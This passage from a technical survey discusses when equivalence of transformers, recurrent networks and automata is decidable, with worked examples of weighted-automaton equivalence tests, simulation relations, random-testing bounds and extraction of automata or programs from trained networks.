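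There are only 2,027 rules, so one can check that the model applies every one correctly, and the rest of the proof is mathematics. But the model has to keep giving exactly the same replies. On a text of 100 tokens, a single move to the right takes almost a million steps. If variations in the hardware's arithmetic caused one error per million replies, the system would complete the move without error only about 38% of the time.

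An earlier experiment, reported in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), used a separate memory instead of a queue. It connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a dictionary that stores text under names. In each cycle, a short program takes the next prompt from the dictionary, inserts the symbol under the simulated tape head, and sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply specifies what to write, which way to move and which prompt to use next, and the program updates the dictionary accordingly. To keep the program from doing the computation itself, Schuurmans restricted it to operations that a finite automaton can perform.

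The simulation of the same 15-state machine needs only 29 different prompts, and the model answered all of them correctly. Other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if … then … else". Cui and colleagues object that this is experimental evidence rather than a constructive proof of how a transformer performs these steps. That is true, but if the replies are deterministic, the argument requires only these 29 correct replies. The more serious limitation is that a table with 29 entries could replace the model, so the experiment establishes what the whole system can compute but very little about the language model.

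Both experiments simulate a universal machine, so if the model's replies stay the same, it is undecidable whether two programs placed in the system's memory lead to the same final answers. The same is true of two prompts given to a single transformer.

The table below lists the memory available under each manager. The last column is about final answers and follows from the derivations above and the earlier results on degrees of undecidability.

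| Context manager | Memory | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the latest N tokens | constant | decidable |
| Summarizes earlier text | constant | decidable |
| Appends one token per step to a queue | proportional to input length | undecidable, Π⁰₁-complete |
| Appends up to two tokens per step | unlimited | undecidable, Π⁰₂-complete |
| Reads and writes external memory | unlimited | undecidable, Π⁰₂-complete |

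Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a system's computational power more than the transformer does. Their theorems support this when each context manager is paired with the best possible transformer, but they do not show that a particular trained transformer would use the available memory well.

### A window that grows with the input

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, study transformers that generate text in the ordinary way, with a fixed number of parameters, fixed precision and a scratchpad of any length. The context window grows with the input. On an input of n tokens, each new token may depend only on the latest s(n) tokens. Li and Wang prove that if s(n) is at least n and never decreases, these transformers can decide exactly the problems that a Turing machine can decide with memory proportional to s(n).

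One direction is simple because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens and dropping the oldest each time it computes a new one.

For the other direction, Li and Wang simulate a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. The window serves as the queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the back. Each token contains a tape symbol and the machine's current state. At each step, the transformer reads the oldest token and appends a new one, and the oldest drops out of the window. The position encoding has to identify the oldest token, so it changes with the window length according to an explicit formula. All other parameters stay the same. The proof uses hard attention.

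In the scratchpad simulations described earlier, the window has to hold the whole record of the computation, so its length grows with the running time. In Li and Wang's simulation, it grows only with the memory. For a computation that takes a billion steps on 1,000 squares of tape, the earlier simulations need a window of about a billion tokens, while Li and Wang's needs about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. However, the transformer may have to write about 1,000 tokens for each step of the machine, or a trillion in total. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, a follow-up by Li and Wang, reduces the number of tokens per step from about s(n) to s(n)ᶜ, where the exponent c can be as small as one likes given enough heads and layers.

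The theorem implies that equivalence is undecidable even when the window is proportional to the input length, since such transformers can decide every problem that linear-space machines can. The theorem assumes that s(n) is at least n, so it does not cover windows of constant length. The simple direction of the proof still applies to those windows, since a transformer that can read only the latest N tokens has finitely many possible windows and is therefore a finite automaton.

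A constant window with no other growing memory therefore makes equivalence decidable, but the system cannot solve any problem that needs more than constant memory. Making the constant larger does not change this. With a million-token window, a system can recognise palindromes that fit in the window, but it will give the wrong answer for some longer texts.

### Is a deployed model Turing-complete?

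One objection is that the undecidability theorems do not apply to deployed models, because these are finite machines. Schuurmans notes that a deterministic language model that can read only text of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton.

Akhlaghpour (2023), in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, first made this objection and later withdrew it because a transformer's architecture has no built-in maximum length. The same weights can process a text of any length, though perhaps not well. Akhlaghpour still rejects the claim that ordinary transformers have been proved Turing-complete. He examines sixteen papers and finds that eight of them describe models that are Turing-complete but differ from transformers in critical ways.

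Akhlaghpour disagrees with Cui and colleagues about whether precision may grow with the input. Akhlaghpour accepts this because the same model can run with more digits, just as a program can move to a computer with more memory. Cui and colleagues consider a model with more digits or a longer window to be a different model. They compare results that rely on such growth to circuit families, which need a new circuit for each input length and do not make any single circuit universal.

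The same weights can be accurately described in two ways, and whether equivalence is decidable depends on which description the checking algorithm receives. If it receives the weights and a rule that determines the precision and window length for every input, then one finite description covers inputs of all lengths, and the undecidability theorems apply. If it receives a model with a fixed window and fixed precision, equivalence is decidable.

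In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) describe the transformer as a programmable computer. The objection that a transformer is only a finite machine does not refute this, because it applies equally to every physical computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is a finite automaton with 2 to the power of about 137 billion states. Programmers still treat it as a Turing machine with a large tape, because a list of its states would be useless. A decision procedure that might have to go through 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases is likewise unusable in practice.

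In principle, two equivalent bounded models always have a proof of equivalence, even if it only lists every case, whereas some equivalent pairs of unbounded models have no proof of equivalence in a given formal system.

The finite-machine objection is weakest for agents, which call a model repeatedly and can save files or run code. The model in each call is finite, but its external memory can grow. Qiao and colleagues prove that one such agent is Turing-complete. Each round simulates one step of a Turing machine, with one call to a transformer deciding whether to continue and another carrying out the step. The tools that connect these calls to the memory are the same for every Turing machine. Repeated calls also create new opportunities for error. In the arithmetic test with GLM4.5-air, the agent made fewer mathematical mistakes than single responses did (126 versus 341) but produced more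 cut-off or wrongly formatted answers (90 versus 11).

Two agents that differ only in the model they call behave identically on every input if everything else in them is deterministic and both models choose the same next token for every possible content of the context window. This holds whatever tools and memory the agents use, because each step starts from the same stored text and produces the same token. Whether the models agree on every window is decidable because only finitely many window contents are possible, although in the worst case the check is as hard as the bounded problems above. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the models may differ only on windows that never occur. Relaxing it would require determining which windows the agent can produce, which is again a halting problem when memory is unlimited.

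## Models with unbounded memory whose equivalence is decidable

Some models can store an unlimited amount of information as they read, yet an algorithm can decide whether any two of them are equivalent. The simplest are recurrent networks without nonlinear operations, which theorists call weighted automata.

### Weighted automata

The state of a weighted automaton is a vector h of n rational numbers, and the automaton has an n × n matrix M(a) for each symbol a. When it reads a, it replaces h with M(a)·h. After the last symbol, it outputs the weight of the string, which is a weighted sum of the entries of h.

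The two automata below compute the value of a binary numeral. Each has a two-dimensional state whose second entry is always 1, so that the matrices can add constants.

| | Automaton A, state (v, 1) | Automaton B, state (u, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | v = 0 | u = 1 |
| Read 0 | v becomes 2v | u becomes 2u − 1 |
| Read 1 | v becomes 2v + 1 | u becomes 2u |
| Output | v | u − 1 |

On the string 1101, both output 13. After n symbols, v can have any of 2ⁿ values, so neither automaton has a finite set of states.

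### A polynomial-time equivalence test

*Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) describes an equivalence test that goes back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's 1961 work. Wen-Guey Tzeng published the first explicit polynomial-time version in 1992.

1. Subtract the two automata. Place their states side by side in one vector and take the difference of their outputs as the new output. For A and B, the vector is (v, 1, u, 1) and the output is v − (u − 1). The two automata are equivalent exactly when this output is 0 on every string.
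2. Start a list with the initial vector. Apply every matrix to every vector in the list, and add each result that is not a weighted sum of vectors already there.
3. Stop when no matrix produces a new direction. The automata are equivalent exactly when the output is 0 for every vector in the list.

Once the matrices map every listed vector to a weighted sum of listed vectors, they also map every weighted sum of listed vectors to another such sum. Every vector the automaton can reach is therefore a weighted sum of listed vectors, so if the output is 0 for every listed vector, it is 0 for every reachable vector.

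For A and B, the list starts with (0, 1, 1, 1). Reading 0 leaves this vector unchanged, while reading 1 gives (1, 1, 2, 1), which is new. From there, the two symbols give

(2, 1, 3, 1) = 2·(1, 1, 2, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 1) and

(3, 1, 4, 1) = 3·(1, 1, 2, 1) − 2·(0, 1, 1, 1).

Both are linear combinations of the two listed vectors, so the list is complete. The output is 0 for each listed vector, which proves that A and B agree on every string.

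If reading 1 instead changed u to 3u − 1 in automaton B, the two automata would still agree on the strings 0 and 1. But 11 would lead to (3, 1, 5, 1), which is not a weighted sum of the first two vectors. Its output would be 3 − 4 = −1, so 11 would be a distinguishing input.

If the automata have n₁ and n₂ dimensions, the list holds at most n₁ + n₂ vectors. If the strings of some length add no vectors, longer strings add none either. Two inequivalent automata therefore differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols, which is 255 symbols when each has 128 dimensions. For two networks with 128 units of 16 bits each and an arbitrary update rule, the earlier limit was 2²⁰⁴⁹ − 2 symbols.

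The test extends only the strings that gave a new vector, so it does not have to try every string of this length. With s symbols it takes about s(n₁ + n₂)³ arithmetic operations. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) gives a faster randomised version. At each step it multiplies each symbol's matrix by a random whole number, adds the results, and applies the sum to a single vector. Equivalent automata always pass, and inequivalent ones pass with a probability of at most 1/K if the random numbers range from 1 to K(n₁ + n₂).

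Weighted automata can also be minimized in polynomial time, whereas minimization is undecidable for ReLU language models. Kiefer proves that any two minimal automata for the same function differ only by a change of basis. Two minimal automata are therefore equivalent exactly when a change of basis turns the weights of one into the weights of the other.

All this assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding is not linear, so two automata that pass the test may still behave differently in floating point.

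### What linear updates cannot compute

Kiefer also gives an exact criterion for which functions a weighted automaton can compute. It uses an infinite table with a row for each string x and a column for each string y, where each entry is the function's value on the combined string xy. An automaton with n dimensions can compute the function if and only if the table has at most n linearly independent rows.

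No weighted automaton computes the function that is 1 on ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, and 0 on all other strings. In the rows for a, aa, aaa, … and the columns for b, bb, bbb, …, its table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so these infinitely many rows are linearly independent. A two-dimensional weighted automaton can still compute the number of a's minus the number of b's.

Whether the equivalence test works also depends on which numbers serve as weights and how the automaton combines them. It always works over the rational numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication. If maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication, no operation corresponds to subtraction, and Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues report that equivalence over the rational numbers is undecidable. In *Weighted one-deterministic-counter automata* (2023), Mathew, Penelle and colleagues report the same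 for natural numbers with minimum and addition.

### Linear recurrent networks

In a second-order recurrent network, each entry of the new state is a function of a weighted sum of products of one input entry and one old-state entry. If the function is the identity and each symbol is a vector with a single 1, the symbol selects the matrix that multiplies the old state. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that such networks with n hidden units compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata with n states. If the weights are rational, the equivalence test for weighted automata therefore applies directly to these networks.

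It also applies if softmax turns the network's linear scores into next-token probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between the tokens' scores. Each difference is a weighted sum of state entries, so one can test in polynomial time whether two networks agree on all of them. For the ReLU language models of Chen and colleagues, the same comparison is undecidable.

A linear, time-invariant state-space layer is even simpler. Suppose it starts from h₀ = 0 and computes hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ with output C·hₜ. An input x contributes C·Aᵏ·B·x to the output k steps later. The matrices CB, CAB, CA²B and so on form the layer's impulse response, and two layers agree on all input sequences exactly when their impulse responses agree. By the same dimension argument as before, comparing the first d₁ + d₂ terms is enough for layers with state dimensions d₁ and d₂, even though the inputs are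 arbitrary real vectors.

Recent linear networks such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7 let the transition matrix depend on the input. In the first layer, the input is only the current token, so each recurrence is still a weighted automaton. The complete networks also contain nonlinear normalization and ReLU layers.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang et al., 2026) shows that the languages of linear recurrent networks belong to PNC¹, the class of problems that can be decided by checking whether the output of an arithmetic circuit is positive, where the circuit's depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve some of the hardest problems in P, which are very probably outside PNC¹. In an experiment on deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, only the nonlinear networks performed well.

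### Accepted strings are harder to compare than weights

A weighted automaton can be used to accept the strings whose weight is above a threshold. No algorithm can decide whether two such automata accept the same strings, even though a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether they give every string the same weight.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some nonempty sequence of the pairs, with repetitions allowed, gives the same word when the first words are joined as when the second words are. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking the first pair and then the second gives aba both ways.

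A weighted automaton can store both words as decimal fractions. If a is written as 11 and b as 12, aba becomes 0.111211. Putting an a in front of a word with value x changes the value to 0.11 + x/100, which is a linear update. With one input symbol for each pair and the state (1, x, y), the automaton can build both words at once. Its output x − y is 0 exactly when the words are equal.

To use a threshold instead of an exact zero, Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs an automaton with the output

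z = 10⁻²ᵐ/99 − (x − y)²,

where m is the number of digits in x. If the words are equal, only the small positive term remains. If they differ, the square is always larger than this term. For the words a and b, for example, the square is 0.0001 and the small term about 0.000001. Six entries are enough for the state, because the new values of x², y² and xy are weighted sums of the old values of 1, x, y, x², y² and xy. The small term can share an entry with x².

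A nonempty string with z > 0 therefore exists exactly when the instance of Post's correspondence problem has a solution. The empty string always has z = 1/99. An algorithm that decides whether this automaton accepts the same strings as one that accepts only the empty string would solve Post's correspondence problem.

Several undecidability results for linear networks follow from this construction by short derivations:

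- If a single ReLU unit processes the output, even exact equality of outputs becomes undecidable, because ReLU(z) is 0 on every nonempty string exactly when there is no solution.
- If a language model gives one token the score z and another the score 0, no algorithm can always decide whether the second is the top choice after every nonempty text. For linear models with a softmax output, equality of next-token probabilities is thus decidable, while equality of the most likely token is not.
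- Merrill and colleagues show that RWKV-7 can simulate every weighted automaton over the rationals, and their networks accept when a final score is positive. With unlimited precision, it is therefore undecidable whether two RWKV-7 networks accept the same strings.

Probabilistic automata are weighted automata whose state is a list of probabilities and whose output is the probability of accepting. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that emptiness is undecidable for them. Rote (2024) notes in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* that later authors almost always credit Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduced the result. The problem is undecidable for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, even with two input symbols and matrix entries limited to 0, 1/2 and 1. Rote also constructs an automaton with seven states for which the problem is undecidable even though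 all its matrices are fixed and only the starting probabilities vary.

For any small ε, one can construct the automata so that either some string has an acceptance probability above 1 − ε or all strings are below ε, and no algorithm can distinguish these two cases. The undecidability therefore does not come from weights very close to the threshold. It also follows that it is undecidable whether two probabilistic automata agree within a tolerance of 1/2, although exact agreement is easy to decide. For whole-string probabilities of consistent ReLU language models, exact agreement is undecidable but agreement within a tolerance is decidable.

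Limiting an automaton's ambiguity, the number of accepting paths it has for a string, recovers part of the decidability. *When is Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (2018) shows that the version with a gap becomes decidable if the ambiguity grows at most polynomially with the string's length. The version without a gap remains undecidable even if the ambiguity grows only linearly.

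Nonlinear layers between linear recurrences also make equivalence undecidable, as in the three-layer state-space model of Alsmann and Lange that checks a counter machine's run. Each recurrence in that model is time-invariant, so comparing short impulse responses would be enough to decide equivalence for the recurrences alone. But the ReLU networks between the layers can test whether a counter is 0, which no linear operation can do.

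### Counters and stacks

A model can test its memory for zero and still have decidable equivalence if the memory is simple enough. Two examples are deterministic one-counter automata, which add a counter with a zero test to a finite automaton, and deterministic pushdown automata, which add a stack instead. "Deterministic" means that the automaton never has a choice of moves.

| Model | Equivalence of accepted strings | A language it cannot recognise |
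|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one counter | NL-complete | palindromes with a marked centre, such as abxba |
| Deterministic, one stack | decidable | abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc, … |
| Deterministic, two counters, one step per symbol | undecidable | palindromes with a marked centre |

Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013), in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, prove that two inequivalent deterministic one-counter automata differ on some string whose length is polynomial in their size. NL is the class of problems that an algorithm allowed to guess can solve with logarithmic memory. It lies inside P, so equivalence of these automata can be decided in polynomial time.

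This is surprising because a counter can replace a very large finite automaton. In an example from the same paper, the input is a row of a's followed by one of the symbols b₁, …, bₙ, and the automaton accepts if the number of a's is divisible by the prime corresponding to that symbol. For the first ten primes, a finite automaton needs more than six billion states because it must track the remainder for every prime until it reads the last symbol. A one-counter automaton needs only about 130 states because it can count the a's, read the last symbol, and then divide by the right prime. Unlike the compact transformers described earlier, these automata remain easy to compare.

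Géraud Sénizergues settled a famous open problem by proving that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata, whose unbounded memory is a stack. The known bounds on the problem's complexity are far apart. Jančar (2018), in *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars*, reports that it is at least as hard as any problem in P, while the best known upper bound is TOWER, a class whose time limits are towers of exponentials that get taller as the input grows. Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic pushdown automata.

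A related problem is to decide whether a pushdown automaton is equivalent to some finite automaton, which has no stack. Leslie Valiant showed in 1975 that this can be decided in doubly exponential time for deterministic pushdown automata. Göller and Parys (2026), in *Weak Bisimulation Finiteness of Pushdown Systems With Deterministic ε-Transitions Is 2-ExpTime-Complete*, extend the bound to systems that may choose between moves when they read a symbol, using a stricter notion of equivalence that compares the available moves at every step. They prove that this more general problem cannot be solved substantially faster in the worst case. If an equivalent finite system exists, the smallest one is at most doubly exponential in size.

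Exact equivalence is undecidable for automata with two counters and zero tests, because such an automaton can check the record of a Minsky machine's run. After n symbols, the two counters can have only about n² different pairs of values, while the binary numeral in automaton A can have 2ⁿ different values. Exact equivalence is nevertheless decidable for weighted automata. Decidability therefore depends less on the amount of memory than on whether the model can test its memory and act on the result.

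Mathew and colleagues combine the two kinds of memory in a weighted automaton with one counter, which can affect the weights but is never affected by their current values. With rational weights, equivalence is decidable in polynomial time. Their later paper, *Equivalence of Deterministic Weighted Real-time One-Counter Automata* (2024), gives a simpler and faster algorithm for a subclass. Nobody knows whether equivalence is decidable when different paths for the same string can change the counter differently. The problem is also open for probabilistic pushdown automata.

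### LSTMs as counter machines

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with memory cells that it updates by the rule

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·gₜ,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and gₜ between −1 and 1. All three depend on the input and on the network's previous output. If both gates are 1 and gₜ is 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler alternative, computes a weighted average of its old state and a new value between −1 and 1. Its state therefore stays in that range and cannot serve as an unlimited counter.

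Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) conclude in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that LSTMs can simulate a simple kind of counter machine that takes one step per symbol, while GRUs are finite automata. With several counters, such a machine can recognise strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but not palindromes. A machine with k counters and q states has at most q(2n + 1)ᵏ configurations after n symbols, which is too few to distinguish the 2ⁿ possible first halves of a binary palindrome when n is large.

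*A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) credits William Merrill with showing that the languages of these LSTMs all belong to a more general class of counter languages. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* covers a 2020 result by Merrill and others that LSTMs are not "rationally recurrent", meaning that weighted automata cannot in general compute their states. The basis test therefore does not apply to LSTMs.

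Idealized LSTMs have gates that are exactly 0 or 1 and cells that can hold any whole number. Equivalence is decidable for those that use one counter, because they act as deterministic one-counter automata, but undecidable for those that use two, because they can check the record of a Minsky machine's run.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a small LSTM and a small GRU to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 100. The LSTM visibly used one cell as a counter and gave correct answers up to n = 256. After that, it began to accept strings with one b too many. Its gates were not exactly 0 or 1, so small errors accumulated, as they would if the cell went up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. The GRU made mistakes from n = 39, well within its training range.

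The trained LSTM is thus close to a counter machine on short strings but not equivalent to one. A proof that two idealized counter machines are equivalent does not show that the corresponding trained networks are. Even with perfect gates, the LSTM would still differ from a counter machine, because a cell stored as a 32-bit floating-point number cannot count past 16,777,216 in steps of 1.

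## Proving or testing equivalence for a particular pair

For two given models, one can look for a proof that they are equivalent or for an input that distinguishes them. The most direct proof matches each state of one model with a state of the other.

### Simulation relations

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines a sequential machine in a way that covers both recurrent networks and automata. The machine has a set of states (finite or infinite), an initial state, a function that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a function that gives the output for each state. Its output on a string is the output of the state it reaches after the last symbol.

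A simulation relation between two such machines is a set of pairs of states, one from each machine, that meets three conditions:

1. The two initial states are related.
2. If two states are related and both machines read the same symbol, the next states are related too.
3. Related states give equal outputs.

If a simulation relation exists, the machines are equivalent. They start in related states (condition 1) and remain in related states after each symbol (condition 2), so their outputs are equal after every string (condition 3).

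Conversely, two equivalent machines always have a simulation relation, namely the set of all pairs of states that they reach on the same string. The difficulty is describing this set, or a larger simulation relation, finitely. For fixed-precision networks, the search through pairs of states lists the set, while for weighted automata a short list of vectors describes it.

For example, consider a network that computes the parity of a string of 0s and 1s. It has two ReLU units, u and v, which start at 0 and change on input x as follows:

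new u = ReLU(u + v − x), new v = ReLU(x − u − v).

The output is u + v. At most one of the two new values is positive, so their sum is |u + v − x|. The parity automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", with outputs 0 and 1. It changes state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

We relate "even" to every network state with u + v = 0, and "odd" to every state with u + v = 1. The initial states are related and the outputs match, which leaves four cases to check for condition 2.

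| Automaton state | u + v | Symbol | New u + v | New automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | even |

These four cases prove that the network and the automaton agree on all strings. The relation also includes states the network never reaches, such as u = 0.3 and v = 0.7, but the proof still holds because these states satisfy the conditions too.

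### Checking a relation and finding one

A computer can check such a relation if linear inequalities describe it. In the last row of the table, for instance, the claim is that for all real numbers u and v with u + v = 1, the new values add up to 0. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every statement that combines linear inequalities and ReLU networks using "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over the real numbers. The first step is to remove the networks by replacing each equation y = ReLU(z) with

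(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

If all the quantifiers are "for every", as they are here, the problem is coNP-complete. The method requires one such check for each input symbol, plus a check of the outputs. It also works for two ReLU networks. For example, if one network is a copy of the other with the values of all its units doubled, the relation is "every entry of the second state is twice the corresponding entry of the first".

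Finding a suitable relation is harder. An algorithm could check, one by one, the relations that linear inequalities with rational coefficients can describe, while also searching for an input on which the networks' outputs differ. It would eventually stop if there is such an input or if one of these relations works. But it cannot stop for every pair, because equivalence is undecidable for ReLU recurrent networks. Some equivalent pairs therefore have no simulation relation of this kind.

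The same problem arises in practice when verifying a single network. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants, which are statements that hold at the start and remain true after every step. In its example, one ReLU unit adds each input to its stored value, the inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the goal is to show that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the stored value is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. Before step 5 it is therefore at most 12, and adding an input of at most 3 gives an output of at most 15.

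The usual alternative is to join five copies of the network into one feed-forward network and verify the combined network. With the invariant, one copy with an extra input for the time t is enough. Jacoby and colleagues report that their method was orders of magnitude faster on networks for speaker recognition. They note that finding invariants automatically is typically undecidable, so their program tries only invariants of certain fixed forms. It may run out of time without an answer.

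One could apply this method to equivalence by running two networks side by side as a single network and proving that the difference between their outputs is always 0. However, the method's invariants bound each stored value separately, which is usually too weak to prove this. In the parity example, separate bounds are not enough to prove that u never exceeds 1, because they allow u = v = 1, and reading a 0 would then give u = 2. The proof needs a fact about the sum u + v.

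### An equivalent pair without a proof

Other kinds of proof may succeed where linear inequalities fail, but no proof system can prove equivalence for every equivalent pair, because equivalence is not semi-decidable. One can also construct a specific equivalent pair that a given system fails to prove equivalent.

Let S be a formal system that never proves a falsehood and whose proofs a computer can check. Let R be the language model that always gives "a" and the end marker a probability of 1/2 each. Now write a Turing machine M that does the following:

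1. It obtains a copy of its own description, which a standard programming technique makes possible.
2. From this description, it computes the weights of the ReLU language model N that is equivalent to R exactly when M never halts. (Chen and colleagues' proof shows how.)
3. It goes through all possible proofs in S, in order of length, and halts if it finds a proof that N is equivalent to R.

If S contained such a proof, M would find it and halt. N would then differ from R, so S would have proved a falsehood. Therefore S contains no such proof, M never halts, and N is equivalent to R.

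This reasoning relies on S never proving a falsehood. If this assumption is added to S as an axiom, the new system can prove that N is equivalent to R, but the same construction gives another equivalent pair that the new system cannot prove equivalent. The reasoning also holds if R is replaced with the one-state automaton from *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, so a proof can be missing even when one of the two models is as simple as possible.

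The pair is contrived, because what N does depends on the proofs in S. It does not suggest that a network and its compressed version would lack a proof of equivalence. Such a proof is more likely to exist but be too long or too hard to find.

### Comparing models one token at a time

Language models produce text in a loop, and comparing a single pass through the loop is often easier than comparing the whole output. Suppose two models always choose the most likely token. If they agree on that token after every possible text, they produce the same full output on every input, by the same argument as for the agents described earlier. The simulation relation here is "both have the same text so far".

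Two models with identical outputs may still choose different tokens after texts that neither ever produces. If only final answers count, their scratchpads may also differ. For example, one model may add 17 and 25 starting with the units and another starting with the tens, and both answer 42.

If the two models sample each token from their next-token probabilities, and these are equal after every text, then each full output has the same probability under both models. Small differences can add up over the tokens of an output. If the probabilities that the models give to any set of next tokens differ by at most δ after every text, then the probabilities of any set of T-token outputs differ by at most Tδ. For δ = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 10 percentage points.

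A claim about what a component does within one forward pass, with a bounded window and fixed precision, covers finitely many cases, though checking them all may take far too long. For example, if the claim is that a component adds two three-digit numbers, and the rest of the text is fixed, there are only a million cases, and one can test them all.

A claim about what the loop eventually produces can be undecidable. In the Gemini 1.5 Pro experiment, for instance, verifying all 2,027 rules does not provide a general method for telling whether two programs for the simulated machine always give the same final answer.

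### What testing can establish

Trying all inputs in order of length finds any difference between two models that always halt, but no computable formula says when to stop.

Random testing gives a different kind of evidence. Suppose that someone draws N inputs independently from some distribution and the models agree on all of them. If they disagree on a fraction p of inputs from this distribution, the probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

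p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If two networks agree on N independent samples from a distribution, then with 95% confidence their disagreement rate on that distribution is below about 3/N. This bound is 0.1% after 3,000 agreeing samples and one in a million after three million. It assumes that nobody used the same samples to choose or adjust the networks, since doing so could have produced the agreement.

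The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution. Suppose training leaves every weight into the two units of the parity network at 0.99 or −0.99 instead of 1 or −1, and the network outputs "odd" when u + v is at least 1/2. Each step then multiplies the correct new sum by 0.99. After a 1 followed by 68 zeros, the sum is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.4998, and the network wrongly outputs "even". It is correct on all shorter strings, because the error after n symbols is at most 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so testing any number of random strings of up to 68 symbols would not reveal the problem.

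An attempted proof would reveal it quickly. If "odd" is related to all sums from 1/2 to 1, the check fails when the sum is 1/2 and the symbol is 0, because the result is 0.495, which is outside that range. A failed check alone does not prove that the models differ, because the network might never reach that state, but it shows where to look for a difference.

### Extracting an automaton

Researchers often claim that a network implements a particular automaton or program. The evidence may be tests on a sample of inputs, tests on all inputs up to some length, or a proof about the extracted program rather than the network.

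Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract automata with L*, the learning algorithm mentioned earlier. L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits the network's answers on particular strings, and it needs a counterexample whenever the proposal is wrong. The researchers look for counterexamples with an approximate check:

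- They group the network's hidden states into regions, and treat each region as one state of a second automaton.
- They explore the proposed automaton and the second automaton side by side until the two conflict.
- They then run the network on the strings involved. If the proposed automaton is wrong about one of them, L* receives that string as a counterexample. If not, the grouping was too coarse, so they split a region and start again.

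Every counterexample is genuine because the network has processed it. However, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, and Weiss and colleagues say their method does not guarantee equivalence. In 54 experiments with networks trained on randomly generated automata, the method recovered the target language exactly 36 times. In one case it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

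The method was most useful for finding errors. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

By the 3/N rule, 2,000 correct answers put the error rate on the test distribution below about 0.15%, but there could still be many errors on strings that this distribution rarely produces. The method could not find a good automaton for this network either. After about three minutes, it had proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

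### Extracting a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) convert recurrent networks into short Python programs. They train the smallest network they can find for a task, simplify its weights, and look for clusters or a regular grid among its hidden states. If they find either, they label the states with bits or integers and then search for formulas that give the next label and the output.

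They tried this on 62 tasks that their networks had learned with 100% test accuracy, using lists of 10 or 20 numbers. For 32 of the tasks, including parity, the resulting program was also 100% accurate. Many of the others failed because noise had put a few wrong entries in the table of labels, or because the network stored information in continuous values, as it did in the tasks of finding the most frequent number.

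When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The extracted program uses the usual method of adding column by column and carrying. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program's method correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

This proof is about the program, and the evidence that the network behaves like it comes from tests on short lists. Two lists of 10 bits have only about a million combinations, so one could test them all, but this would not cover longer lists.

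A simulation relation could extend the proof about the program to the network. One could use linear inequalities to define a region around each of the four clusters, and relate each region to the corresponding values of the program's two variables. The network reads one of four pairs of bits at each step, so there are 16 combinations of region and input. For each combination, one would check that every point in the region moves to the correct region. If all 16 checks succeed and the outputs match, the proof also applies to the network with exact arithmetic. The checks might fail, for example if small errors build up as they do in the imperfect parity network.

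Michaud and colleagues suggest extending their method to transformers, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites their work, is about attention.

### Proofs of accuracy

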